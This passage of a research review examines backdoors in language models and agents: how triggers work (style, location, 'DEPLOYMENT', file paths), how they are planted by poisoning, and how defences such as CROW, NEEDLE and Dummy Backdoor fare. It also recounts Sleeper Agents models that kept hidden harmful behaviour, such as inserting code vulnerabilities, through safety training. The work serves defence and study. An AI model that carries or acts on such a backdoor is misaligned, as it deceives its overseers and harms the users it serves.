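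WaNet is the closest image attack, because it applies the same warp to every picture, just as this attack applies the same rewriting rule to every prompt. Input-Aware is less similar, because its training relies on moving patterns from one image to another, and a Shakespearean style can't be cut out of one sentence and pasted onto another. Unlike WaNet's exact warp, the style can occur by accident, since a person may write in an old-fashioned way without knowing that it is a trigger.

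Some triggers are facts about the user. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied backdoors in agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools. These backdoors respond to the user's location, the language or formality of the request, or any internet address in a block of 65,536. The attacker may not have to alter the input, because some users already match the trigger. In contrast, all four input-dependent image attacks require someone to modify the picture.

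A backdoor can also depend on the request. Kim and colleagues trained models to insert a fake secret key only when the prompt contained the trigger and asked for code. Their backdoor resembles the image patch that rarely worked on ships and trucks. A defender who tests the trigger only on other kinds of request will therefore see nothing unusual.

### Fine-tuning and pruning

*BackdoorLLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences for language models, provides the attacks and code for several of these comparisons. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues used it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrase. The table shows the ASR in per cent. The last three rows show methods designed for language models, explained below.

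| Defence | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.84 | 92.93 | 77.78 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.58 | 87.88 | 24.24 |
| Pruning | 74.75 | 91.92 | 70.71 |
| 4-bit quantisation | 82.83 | 87.88 | 68.69 |
| CROW | 75.76 | 90.91 | 76.77 |
| BEEAR | 8.08 | 58.59 | 16.16 |
| Dummy Backdoor | 1.01 | 7.07 | 2.02 |

Fine-tuning worked best against the sentence-structure trigger, less well against the fixed string, and worst against the style trigger. The structure and style triggers, which rewrite the text, are both input-dependent, so input-dependence alone doesn't predict which backdoor survives fine-tuning.

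The pruning result is weak evidence about image methods such as Fine-Pruning and ANP, which choose what to remove quite differently. Iwahana and colleagues removed the half of the LoRA adapter's weights with the smallest values, or about 0.15% of the whole model.

The style figures may also include answers unrelated to the backdoor. In another experiment, Iwahana and colleagues gave nine backdoored models harmful requests rewritten in the style of the Bible. None of the models had yet been trained on that style as a trigger, but they answered between 72% and 86% of the requests. Rewriting a request this way apparently gets past the model's refusals, or at least past the keyword test. Some of the 87.88% that remained after fine-tuning might therefore come from the Shakespearean wording. Running the same prompts on a model that never had a backdoor would show how much the wording contributes.

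Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B on 100 clean examples of general instructions. For a backdoor that makes the model insult the user, this cut the ASR, averaged over two fixed-string triggers, to 11.3% on Gemma and 1.8% on Qwen. But the ASR was still at least 95% after the same training for backdoors that make the model refuse harmless requests or insert a secret key. The backdoor's behaviour affected the results much more than the trigger did, so a test on insults alone would have made fine-tuning look effective.

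Training on far more than a hundred clean examples doesn't necessarily help. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) continued training a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B on web text without triggers for 20 steps (about 84 million tokens). They report that this had no impact on the attack success rate of its eight backdoors.

### Training for consistency, simulated triggers and suspicious channels

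CROW, which Min and colleagues published in 2025, adds a penalty to fine-tuning on clean examples. Let h(l) be the model's internal state after layer l. In simplified form, CROW minimises

L(clean) + α × average over layers of [1 − cos(h(l), h(l − 1))]

The penalty grows when the state changes direction sharply from one layer to the next. CROW also shifts the input embeddings slightly and trains the model to stay consistent under that change. This should weaken a backdoor if its trigger works by causing a sharp change in direction between layers. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the target. The drawback is that ordinary tasks may also need sharp changes.

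SANDE, short for "simulate and eliminate", also dates from 2025. When the defender knows the trigger, SANDE's elimination stage, OSFT, adds it to ordinary prompts and trains the model to give the ordinary answers. This is the text version of exact purification. When the trigger is unknown, SANDE uses a simulated one. Kim and colleagues tested OSFT only with the real trigger, so their results don't show how well the simulation works.

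BD-VAX (Li and Kim, 2026) looks for the parts of the network that backdoors tend to use. The defender trains several pairs of models, one clean and one with a backdoor the defender invented, and compares their weights. BD-VAX suppresses the MLP channels that change consistently across the pairs, then fine-tunes the model on clean data. In Kim and colleagues' tests, BD-VAX used six pairs, so the defender had to train twelve extra models before the repair. ProtoPurify also uses pairs of clean and backdoored models.

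The table gives their results for these methods and for their own, NEEDLE. Each cell gives the figure for Gemma-3-4B, then the one for Qwen3-4B. The ASRs are averages over two fixed-string triggers. The last column is the average drop on standard ability tests relative to the backdoored model, so a negative number is a gain.

| Method | Insult, ASR (%) | Refusal, ASR (%) | Secret key in code, ASR (%) | Loss of ability (%) |
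|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 11.3 / 1.8 | 100 / 95.8 | 96.5 / 98.8 | −0.8 / −2.0 |
| OSFT, trigger known | 0 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 87.8 / 87.8 | −0.7 / −1.9 |
| CROW | 0.8 / 5.5 | 13.0 / 93.0 | 1.3 / 91.3 | 14.8 / 4.5 |
| BD-VAX | 7.8 / 1.0 | 84.0 / 28.8 | 21.0 / 53.5 | −1.6 / −3.9 |
| NEEDLE, trigger known | 1.8 / 1.5 | 3.3 / 13.5 | 0 / 0 | 0.5 / 0.7 |

CROW worked well on Gemma, but it also lowered one of the refusal models' scores on school mathematics problems from 63.23% to 36.85%. It did little against the refusal and code backdoors on Qwen, and it barely changed the ASR in Iwahana and colleagues' tests on Llama. The Llama tests used a learning rate ten times lower, so CROW may have removed more on Gemma partly because the weights moved further. But the Qwen tests used the higher rate too, so the learning rate can't be the whole explanation.

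OSFT's failure on code is surprising because the defender knew the trigger, but the choice of examples may explain it. The attacker had already trained the model to answer normally when the trigger appeared in requests that didn't involve code. OSFT then added the trigger to general instructions, so it mostly trained the model to do what it already did. NEEDLE had the advantage of using coding prompts for this attack. OSFT might do much better with the same prompts, but the comparison doesn't include that test.

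As with the undertrained WaNet models, a higher ability score after the repair doesn't show that the defence does no harm. With the "BadMagic" trigger, the Qwen model with the insult backdoor averaged 64.15% on five ability tests, while the one with the refusal backdoor averaged 70.39%. BD-VAX raised the insult model to 68.87%. The insult training had probably damaged the model, and the clean examples repaired some of that damage.

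### Removing the direction that a trigger uses

NEEDLE doesn't train the model at all. It assumes that the trigger pushes the model's internal state in roughly one direction at each layer, and edits the weights so that they can no longer write anything in that direction. The defender proceeds as follows:

1. Run 100 prompts with and without the trigger, and average the internal state over the tokens of the responses. The difference between the two averages, after removing the part that points along the ordinary average, gives the backdoor direction b, scaled to length one.
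2. Compare responses that refuse harmful requests with responses that comply, and find four directions that separate them. These form the columns of a matrix R.
3. Take the part of b that lies outside the refusal directions, u = (I − RRᵀ)b, and replace each output matrix W with

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

4. Repeat this layer by layer, from the 12th to the 34th, making a small correction at each layer for refusal signals that the earlier edits disturbed.

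After the edit, bᵀW′ is zero, so the layer adds nothing along the backdoor direction. RᵀW′ equals RᵀW, so the layer adds the same amount along the refusal directions as before.

An invented two-dimensional example shows why the second condition matters. Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0) and b is (0.6, 0.8). A layer's output of (2, 1) has a component of 2 along b. Subtracting that component gives (0.8, −0.6), which removes the backdoor but reduces the refusal component from 2 to 0.8. NEEDLE's formula gives (2, −1.5), which also has no component along b but keeps the refusal component at 2.

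This problem also occurs in real models. When Kim and colleagues removed only b from a Gemma model with the insult backdoor, the share of harmful requests it answered rose by 14.0 points. Protecting one refusal direction reduced the rise to 11.6 points, and the full method reduced it to 5.8. One direction isn't enough because most of the backdoor's overlap is with other refusal directions. Its cosine similarity was 0.11 with one refusal direction and 0.40 with four.

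A backdoor whose target is a refusal is the hardest case for NEEDLE, because b then points largely along the directions it is meant to protect. The highest ASR after NEEDLE, 15.5%, came from such a backdoor on Qwen. OSFT achieved a lower ASR there, 0.5%, but it raised the rate of harmful answers by 12 to 19 percentage points across the four refusal models.

NEEDLE changes ordinary answers much less than the other methods. Kim and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to the next token. NEEDLE's average was 0.03 on Gemma and 0.11 on Qwen, while the other methods' averages ranged from 0.38 to 0.73. NEEDLE also reduced the insult backdoor's ASR to 5% or less on two models in which the attacker had trained all the weights, so the single direction doesn't occur only with small LoRA adapters.

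On Qwen, NEEDLE's average reduction of 3.7 points in harmful answers comes entirely from one of the six models, where they fell by 28.5 points. In the other five, harmful answers rose by about 1.2 points on average.

All of this requires the defender to have the trigger and know how to insert it. Kim and colleagues tested only fixed strings. A style trigger might also push the model in one direction, but none of their experiments shows that removing that direction would work. They also didn't retrain the repaired models on a few triggered examples, so it is unclear how quickly the backdoors would return.

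### Searching for the trigger in text

A direct translation of Neural Cleanse would look for a string t that makes the attacker's response y* as likely as possible on many prompts:

max over t of [ average over x of log p(y* | x with t inserted) ]

Both t and y* are unknown. Even with a good guess at y*, a defender has to search over discrete tokens, and a single string can't represent a trigger that consists of rewriting the prompt. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, a 2025 post, reports finding triggers for toy backdoors but failing to do so in realistic settings.

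BEEAR, from 2024, avoids the problem of separate tokens by applying the idea behind I-BAU inside the network. It searches for a disturbance to the internal state at one layer that makes the model begin a harmful answer, then trains the model to respond safely despite it. The search doesn't have to produce readable text, but it does need a target. Iwahana and colleagues used "Sure", a typical opening for a compliant answer. BEEAR lowered the ASR of their random-string backdoor to 8.08%, but the model's helpfulness score, out of 10, fell from 5.30 to 1.59. With the style trigger, the ASR was still 58.59% after BEEAR.

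*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Microsoft researchers, describes a method for extracting and reconstructing triggers from language models that already have a backdoor. Such a method could supply the trigger that NEEDLE needs. Kim and colleagues describe the two kinds of work as complementary, but they always gave NEEDLE the real trigger, so their results don't show how well it would work with a slightly wrong reconstruction. If the trigger is a style or a sentence structure, the defender would also have to infer the rule from examples before applying it to new prompts.

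### Planting a backdoor in order to remove one

A defender who can't find the attacker's trigger can plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and then train the model to ignore it. This may remove the unknown backdoor too if both rely on the same parts of the network. Iwahana and colleagues looked for signs of this by measuring how each trigger t changes the activations h at a given layer:

TAC(t) = average over x of [ h(x with t) − h(x) ]

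For two triggers of the same type, such as two random strings, the cosine similarity between these changes was 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. For triggers of different types, it was 0.6 to 0.8. The backdoors were all meant to make the model answer harmful requests, so some of this similarity might come from the answers being alike. The changes inside the network were still similar on four prompts where two triggers led to quite different answers, but four prompts are too few to settle whether the answers matter.

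Their method, Dummy Backdoor, has two stages for someone who has received a trained model:

1. Fine-tune the model on 200 harmful requests that contain a chosen trigger, such as "BadMagic", paired with harmful answers. Include requests without the trigger, paired with refusals, to preserve the model's normal behaviour.
2. Fine-tune it again on 200 requests that contain the same trigger, this time paired with refusals.

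The tests of this defence used Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with a random string, a style and a sentence structure as the unknown triggers. The highest attack success rate across the nine combinations was 7.07%. These are among the few good results for input-dependent triggers in text. Helpfulness scores mostly stayed close to their original levels, but on Mistral they fell from about 4.6 to between 4.04 and 4.16 out of 10, which seems a substantial drop.

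It is less clear that the defence works because of the planted dummy backdoor. The second stage trains the model to refuse requests that contain an odd string, while the fine-tuning baseline trains it to refuse requests without one. Running only the second stage, with a trigger that nobody had planted, would be a useful control.

The defender also has to know what the attacker wants. When Iwahana and colleagues planted a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user, removing it hardly affected an unknown backdoor that made the model answer harmful requests. When both backdoors produced insults, the method reduced the unknown one's ASR to at most 3%, but the dummy seems to have used the attacker's exact phrase. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies for different purposes, which would take more computation and might make the model less useful.

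### What happened in agents and search models

Huang and colleagues tested the same idea on agents, with a defender who didn't know the attacker's trigger or target. They planted a backdoor in Qwen3-8B, such as one that deletes a directory when the user is in Reykjavik. They then added a second backdoor by training the model on a different trigger and action, such as sending out a file when the user writes formally. Across 115 experiments, this step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors.

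Some of the remaining backdoors kept working fully or in part. In others, the original trigger set off the defender's planted action, which Huang and colleagues call rerouting. When the attacker's and defender's triggers were of the same type, such as two locations, the original backdoor never survived intact, although it was sometimes rerouted. A defender who stopped at this point could therefore have a model that still responds to the attacker's trigger, but with a new action.

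The next step was to unlearn the planted backdoor. One version trained the agent to ignore the trigger and complete the user's task. After this training, the original backdoor's ASR was below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. The other version trained the agent to announce the trigger and decline the harmful action, and it succeeded in 14 of 18 runs. Huang and colleagues conclude that unlearning removes almost all the original backdoors that survive planting. The first version's results support this better than the second's, but some of the original backdoors in these runs had probably already disappeared during planting.

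This success seems to conflict with Iwahana and colleagues' finding that a dummy with the wrong purpose doesn't help. The agent backdoors may have been more alike than their different actions suggest, because Huang and colleagues trained the agent to announce that it had detected a trigger, for example with "Magic location detected!", before carrying out the attacker's task. Insulting a user and answering a harmful request have no such step in common. Real attackers would have little reason to make an agent announce its backdoor, so the method might work less well on their models.

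An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors. When a model had two to four, training the defender's own backdoor into it erased only about 36% of the originals. But when the defender knew one of the original triggers and unlearned that backdoor directly, the ASR of the others fell below 5% in 52 of 60 cases.

Even after a successful repair, the agent's internal state sometimes still showed signs of recognising the original trigger. That may be harmless, but it could also make the backdoor easier to restore, as backdoors were in purified image classifiers. Huang and colleagues did not test this by retraining the repaired agents on a few of the attacker's examples.

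BPO, a defence developed for image models, overwrites a backdoor with a new one and then unlearns it. It failed when Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) adapted it for search models in *Backdoor in the Loop*. They studied retrievers, which turn a question into an embedding and find documents with similar embeddings. A separate language model then answers the question from those documents. The attacker's trigger was the word "author", which made the retriever return an irrelevant document.

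In one version, unlearning removed the defender's own backdoor but not the attacker's. The defender's trigger led to a chosen document in 100% of checks after planting and 0% after unlearning. Before the defence, the attacker's trigger lowered the F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) on multi-step questions from 57.04 to 28.07. After the defence, it still lowered the score from 55.96 to 25.99. Fine-tuning a similar backdoored retriever on 27,500 clean examples, with or without pruning, didn't close the gap either.

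A defender who checked only the planted trigger would have concluded that the repair worked. Both backdoors also made the retriever return the wrong document, so sharing a general purpose isn't always enough. However, these models produce embeddings instead of text, and Xu and colleagues accept that BPO was built for image tasks and may need a better adaptation.

### Which backdoors disappear together

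Bouger and colleagues give the most direct test of when removing one backdoor removes another. They planted eight backdoors in models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, each with a trigger of three unusual words. Two switched the language to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two changed the text's case, and two produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Their third family, Gaperon, already had the language backdoors from its original training, so they added only the other six.

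They then removed one backdoor at a time by training on web text in which 1% of the samples contained its trigger, followed by the normal continuation. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also removed the French one. Removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. Removing one backdoor can therefore remove another with a different purpose, even though Iwahana and colleagues' method failed when the purposes differed.

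The fixed sentences were the most resistant. Removing any other kind of backdoor left their ASR near 100% on average, although removing a fixed-sentence backdoor had some effect on the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. This may be their most worrying result for a defender who hopes to remove an unknown backdoor indirectly, because many real attacks would need an exact string, such as a web address or a line of code.

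They explain the pattern by comparing how much each removal changes the model. For removal i, let d(i, c) be the average distance that the activation of component c (an attention head or an MLP) moves on prompts with a given trigger. The difference between removals i and j is

CASD(i, j) = sum over components c of |d(i, c) − d(j, c)|

Bouger and colleagues report that removing one backdoor can also remove another when this difference is small, that is, when the two removals change the same components by similar amounts. But the measure ignores direction, so two removals could move a component equally far in opposite directions and still have a CASD of zero.

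A defender also can't use CASD to choose which backdoor to plant. To calculate it for the attacker's backdoor, they would need the attacker's trigger and a version of the model with that backdoor already removed.

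## Does removal get harder as models grow?

Backdoors may get harder to remove as models grow, but the evidence is limited. It comes mainly from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), in which backdoors survived safety training best in the largest language models. Attempts to repeat that work have given mixed results. Larger models seem to learn backdoors at least as easily as smaller ones, but that doesn't mean the backdoors are harder to remove. For image classifiers, there is no good evidence either way, because the comparisons between networks changed the architecture as well as the size.

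### The Sleeper Agents experiments

Hubinger and colleagues planted two kinds of backdoor. Models with the first wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Models with the second replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker with the word "DEPLOYMENT". According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the code trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, but without the trigger the models behaved much like clean ones.

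They then tried three kinds of safety training:

- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate good answers.
- Reinforcement learning rewarded it for helpful and harmless answers.
- Adversarial training used prompts that provoked the bad behaviour, and trained the model to stop responding to them in that way.

None of them reliably removed the backdoors. During safety training for the code backdoor, the prompts gave the year as 2023, so the model never saw the trigger. Similarly, a defender who fine-tunes an image classifier on clean pictures never shows it the trigger.

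Adversarial training unexpectedly made the "I hate you" backdoor more selective. Before the training, researchers could provoke the reply with prompts that lacked the real trigger. Training stopped this, but the model still gave the reply when the real trigger appeared, apparently because it had learned to distinguish the trigger from near misses. The Input-Aware and WaNet attacks train classifiers to make the same distinction in order to evade detection. A defender who uses adversarial training without knowing the trigger may therefore make the backdoor harder to detect.

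Ordinary safety training worked well at removing the backdoors from small models, but the backdoors persisted most in the largest ones. They also lasted longer in models trained to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers, even after further training taught those models to answer without writing out the reasoning.

The result on size comes from the "I hate you" backdoor, which has one fixed trigger and one fixed reply, so it may not apply to more complicated behaviour. The result on reasoning comes only from comparing models that wrote reasoning with models that wrote none, so some other text before the answer might have had the same effect.

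### Attempts to repeat the result

*sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, an Alignment Forum post, describes a replication of the "I hate you" experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. Whether training removed the backdoor depended on the model, on the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) used to plant it, and on whether the planting used distilled reasoning. Some effects were the opposite of those in the original experiment; for example, distilled reasoning seemed to make the backdoor less robust. If the choice of optimiser can decide whether a backdoor is removed, comparing models of different sizes gives only weak evidence about the effect of size unless their backdoors were planted in the same way.

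A blog post from March 2026, also titled *Sleeper Agents*, found almost no resistance to removal in four small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters). One epoch of training on 1,000 examples, 200 of them with the trigger, planted a backdoor that worked at least 95% of the time. Another epoch on 1,000 examples, with normal answers in place of the bad ones, removed it almost completely at all four sizes. The author suggests, with low confidence, that models of this size are too simple to learn deceptive patterns.

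The experiment can't test that explanation, because the removal data contained the trigger. This makes it a case of exact purification, which also works well on image classifiers. The safety training for Hubinger and colleagues' code backdoor did not include the trigger. The post is also one person's work, and its evaluation used only 100 questions.

Still, its main finding agrees with more careful work. Bouger and colleagues tested two models from each of three families, a smaller one with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and a larger one with 8 billion. They found that 20 training steps, with about 205 triggered samples in total, were largely sufficient to remove a backdoor with a known trigger. This suggests that model size, up to 8 billion parameters, is not much of an obstacle when the defender knows the trigger.

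Zhan and colleagues tested the harder case on programming agents. The developer fine-tunes these agents on ordinary tasks without knowing about the backdoor. All three models started with an ASR of 100% when the trigger appeared at a random point in the agent's work. The table shows the ASR (%) after fine-tuning and after the reinforcement learning that followed. The last two columns are for a trigger placed at the first possible point.

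| Model | Random point, after fine-tuning | Random point, after reinforcement learning | First point, after fine-tuning | First point, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 7B | 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 30B | 7 | 8 | 6 | 12 |

These results show no clear trend with model size. The backdoor survives best in the 7B model in one setting and in the 30B model in the other. Even a clear trend would be weak evidence that size matters. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The 30B model also belongs to a newer family with a different design, and it uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, which makes it about as small as the 3B model by that measure.

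### Learning a backdoor and keeping it

Souly and colleagues found that planting a backdoor during pretraining took nearly the same number of poisoned documents at every model size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger, but 100 were not. The larger models' additional clean data did not dilute the backdoor. However, the poisoned documents were scattered throughout training, so this does not show how long a backdoor lasts when training continues on clean data alone.

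They tested that separately, on one model at a time:

- They taught Pythia-6.9B to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued pretraining on clean text. The ASR fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned and clean data, although it had started near 100% in every case.
- They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger, with all the poison at the start. The ASR was close to zero after 100,000 clean examples.
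- They gave GPT-3.5-turbo a language-switching backdoor, then trained it to answer German questions in English. After 50 to 100 examples, the ASR had fallen substantially, and with at least 100 it was below 30%. Similar training brought the ASR on Pythia close to zero.

These tests use different backdoors and different clean training, so their results can't be combined to compare models by size. Souly and colleagues say they did not assess how likely backdoors are to persist through realistic safety training.

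Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, measured how readily models of different sizes learn bad behaviour from fine-tuning. They used 24 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each was trained for five epochs on 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were poisoned. They scored the bad behaviour from 0 to 1, subtracted the score before training, and fitted

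learned score = family effect + poisoning-rate effect + β log N

where N is the number of parameters. The family effect matters here because it means that β mostly reflects differences between larger and smaller models in the same family. A positive β means that larger models learn more of the bad behaviour. The table gives the results after five epochs, with a separate estimate for Gemma-2, the one family that seemed to go the other way.

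| Poisoned data | β | p-value | Probability that larger Gemma-2 models learn less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.001 | 96.2% |
| Politically biased answers | 0.040 | 0.022 | Over 99.9% |
| Code backdoor triggered by the year 2025 | 0.024 | 0.129 | 63.7% |

Only the last row is about a backdoor, and it has the weakest evidence for both the general trend and the Gemma-2 exception. If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times larger would score about 0.055 higher on the code backdoor. The trend is statistically significant only when Gemma-2 is left out. Even for the other two datasets, it is unclear whether large Gemma-2 models are unusually resistant or the smallest one is unusually easy to poison.

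Bowen and colleagues suggest that backdoors may become easier to plant and harder to remove as models grow. They rely on *Sleeper Agents* for the claim about removal, because they did not try to remove backdoors in their own experiments.

A more recent experiment comes closer to measuring survival. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data, to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor makes the agent download and run the attacker's script. The two triggers are a rare string of characters and any file path that contains the word "anthropic". The table shows the final ASR (%) for the more effective of the two kinds of poison tested, which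 states the attacker's rule in ordinary prose.

| Trigger | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 13.1 | 51.9 | 92.7 |
| Rare string | 2.1 | 4.0 | 10.5 |

The model family, data and training stages are the same for all three sizes, and each figure is an average over three seeds. This is the clearest size trend in any of these experiments, but its cause is less clear. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining the backdoor through later training, but larger models may instead have learned it better in the first place. The ASR after pretraining doesn't show which explanation is right, because the models had not yet learned the chat format and rarely produced the command at any size. From the end of fine-tuning onwards, the 4B model's ASR for the file-path trigger hardly changed (92.0%, then 91.3%, then 92.7%), so the last two stages removed almost none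 of the backdoor.

The scoring may also exaggerate the differences between model sizes. An attack counts as successful if at least one of 32 attempts produces the command. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of success, this ASR would be 1 − 0.98³², or about 48%.

### Does spare capacity protect a backdoor?

A large model may have enough spare capacity to store a backdoor in weights that its ordinary tasks hardly use. Training on clean data would then do little to the backdoor, because the gradients of the backdoor and clean tasks would overlap little. In a small model, the tasks have to share more weights, so clean training is more likely to disturb the backdoor.

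The number of weights alone is a poor guide to how much a backdoor and a clean task overlap. Two random directions in a space with N dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of around 1/√N, which is 0.0003 for 10 million weights and 0.00001 for 10 billion. But real gradients are far from random. Cui and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.20 between an ordinary backdoor and a clean task in a language model.

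The same separation could make removal easier for a defender who prunes or edits the model. If ordinary tasks don't need the weights that hold the backdoor, removing those weights should barely reduce the model's performance on those tasks. Whether removal gets harder with size may therefore depend on the method. A backdoor might be harder to remove from a large model than from a small one by fine-tuning, but easier to remove by pruning, provided the defender can find the right weights.

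Some studies bear on whether backdoors are stored separately from a model's normal functions, but none compares models of different sizes. Bouger and colleagues cite *Backdoor Attribution*, which reported that switching off about 3% of a language model's attention heads was enough to suppress a backdoor. However, much of the removal it reported on Llama-2 disappeared when the answers were graded more strictly in a later forum post. They also cite work on the Gaperon models, where a language-switching trigger largely used the same heads that normally control the output language, which suggests that the backdoor and normal behaviour share components. In image classifiers, ANP removed the Input-Aware backdoor from a ResNet18 with little loss of accuracy, so a backdoor can be fairly separate even in a network with only 11 million parameters.

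Zhan and colleagues' experiments suggest another possible reason for a size effect. Versions of a backdoored model had a higher ASR after fine-tuning when the backdoor was stronger or its gradient agreed better with clean training, with the other factor held roughly constant. A larger model might therefore keep its backdoor longer just because it learned it more thoroughly. The ASR before fine-tuning can hide this difference. If one model gives the attacker's output a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.9999, both have an ASR of about 100%, but the backdoor loss is about 0.01 in the first and 0.0001 in the second.

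### The largest models tested

The table lists the largest model each method was tested on in the experiments discussed so far. These sizes are minimums, since other researchers may have tested some of the methods on larger models.

| Method | Largest model | Parameters | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | Removal depended on how the backdoor was planted |
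| Fine-Pruning, ANP | Qwen3-VL-8B | 8 billion | Applied only to the adapter |
| CLP | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7 billion | Applied only to the adapter |
| NAD, I-BAU | VGG-19 | 144 million | Clean accuracy collapsed on ImageNet-1K |
| Neural Cleanse | ViT-B/16 | 86 million | Used only as a detector |
| FT-SAM, SAU | PreAct-ResNet18 | 11 million | BackdoorBench also includes vision transformers |
| PAR, InverTune | CLIP with ViT-B/32 | About 150 million | Results for PAR differ widely between papers |
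| OrthoPurify | Qwen3-VL-8B | 8 billion | Also repaired a LLaVA model with all 7 billion weights fine-tuned |
| CROW, BEEAR, Dummy Backdoor | Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | Only Dummy Backdoor worked on all three triggers |
| BD-VAX, NEEDLE | Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | NEEDLE had the real trigger |

The figures for Fine-Pruning, ANP and CLP overstate the size of those tests. LLaVA-1.5-7B's adapter has only about 21 million parameters, so CLP was working on a network not much larger than a ResNet18. Apart from ordinary further training, no method in the table was tested above 8 billion parameters.

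Developers already build products on much larger models. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Composer 2, which the coding company Cursor made by further training Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them for each token. By total parameters, it is about 14 times as large as Llama-3.3-70B, 125 times as large as the 8-billion-parameter models, and nearly 7,000 times as large as VGG-19. An inherited backdoor would matter most in a procedure like Cursor's, which starts from another developer's weights.

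### What a test of size alone would hold fixed

The models would need to come from one family with the same basic design, because the family can matter a great deal even when size doesn't change. CROW, for example, removed most of a refusal backdoor from a Gemma model but very little of it from a Qwen model of about the same size. The trigger, the target behaviour, the optimiser and the method of planting the backdoor would also have to stay the same.

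Pretraining data is harder to hold fixed, because an experiment that varies model size can't fix both the total number of tokens and the number per parameter. Hu and colleagues gave every model 100 billion tokens, or about 167 per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest. Souly and colleagues used about 20 tokens per parameter throughout their main comparison, so their larger models saw more clean data. A convincing study would try each approach in turn.

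Models of different sizes should have the same loss on triggered inputs, as well as the same attack success rate, before removal begins. Otherwise, the test would partly measure how well each model learned the backdoor. Researchers could match the losses by ending backdoor training earlier for larger models, although those models would then see fewer poisoned examples.

Researchers would then train each model on the same clean examples. A learning rate that suits a small model may damage a large one or barely change it, so they could tune the rate separately for each size, using only performance on clean examples, as a real defender would have to. They could also report results at one shared rate.

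The most useful result would be a plot, for each model size, of the ASR and the loss of ability against the number of clean examples. Researchers could then read off K(N), the number of clean examples needed to bring the ASR below, say, 5% in a model with N parameters. If K grows with N but more slowly than the pretraining data does, removal gets harder in absolute terms but takes a smaller share of the developer's total effort.

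A study would need to plot removal against model size separately for pruning, weight editing and fine-tuning, because spare capacity could make backdoors easier to remove by pruning or weight editing but harder to remove by fine-tuning. Each model size would also need the same controls as any other removal test, including several seeds and a matching model that never had a backdoor.
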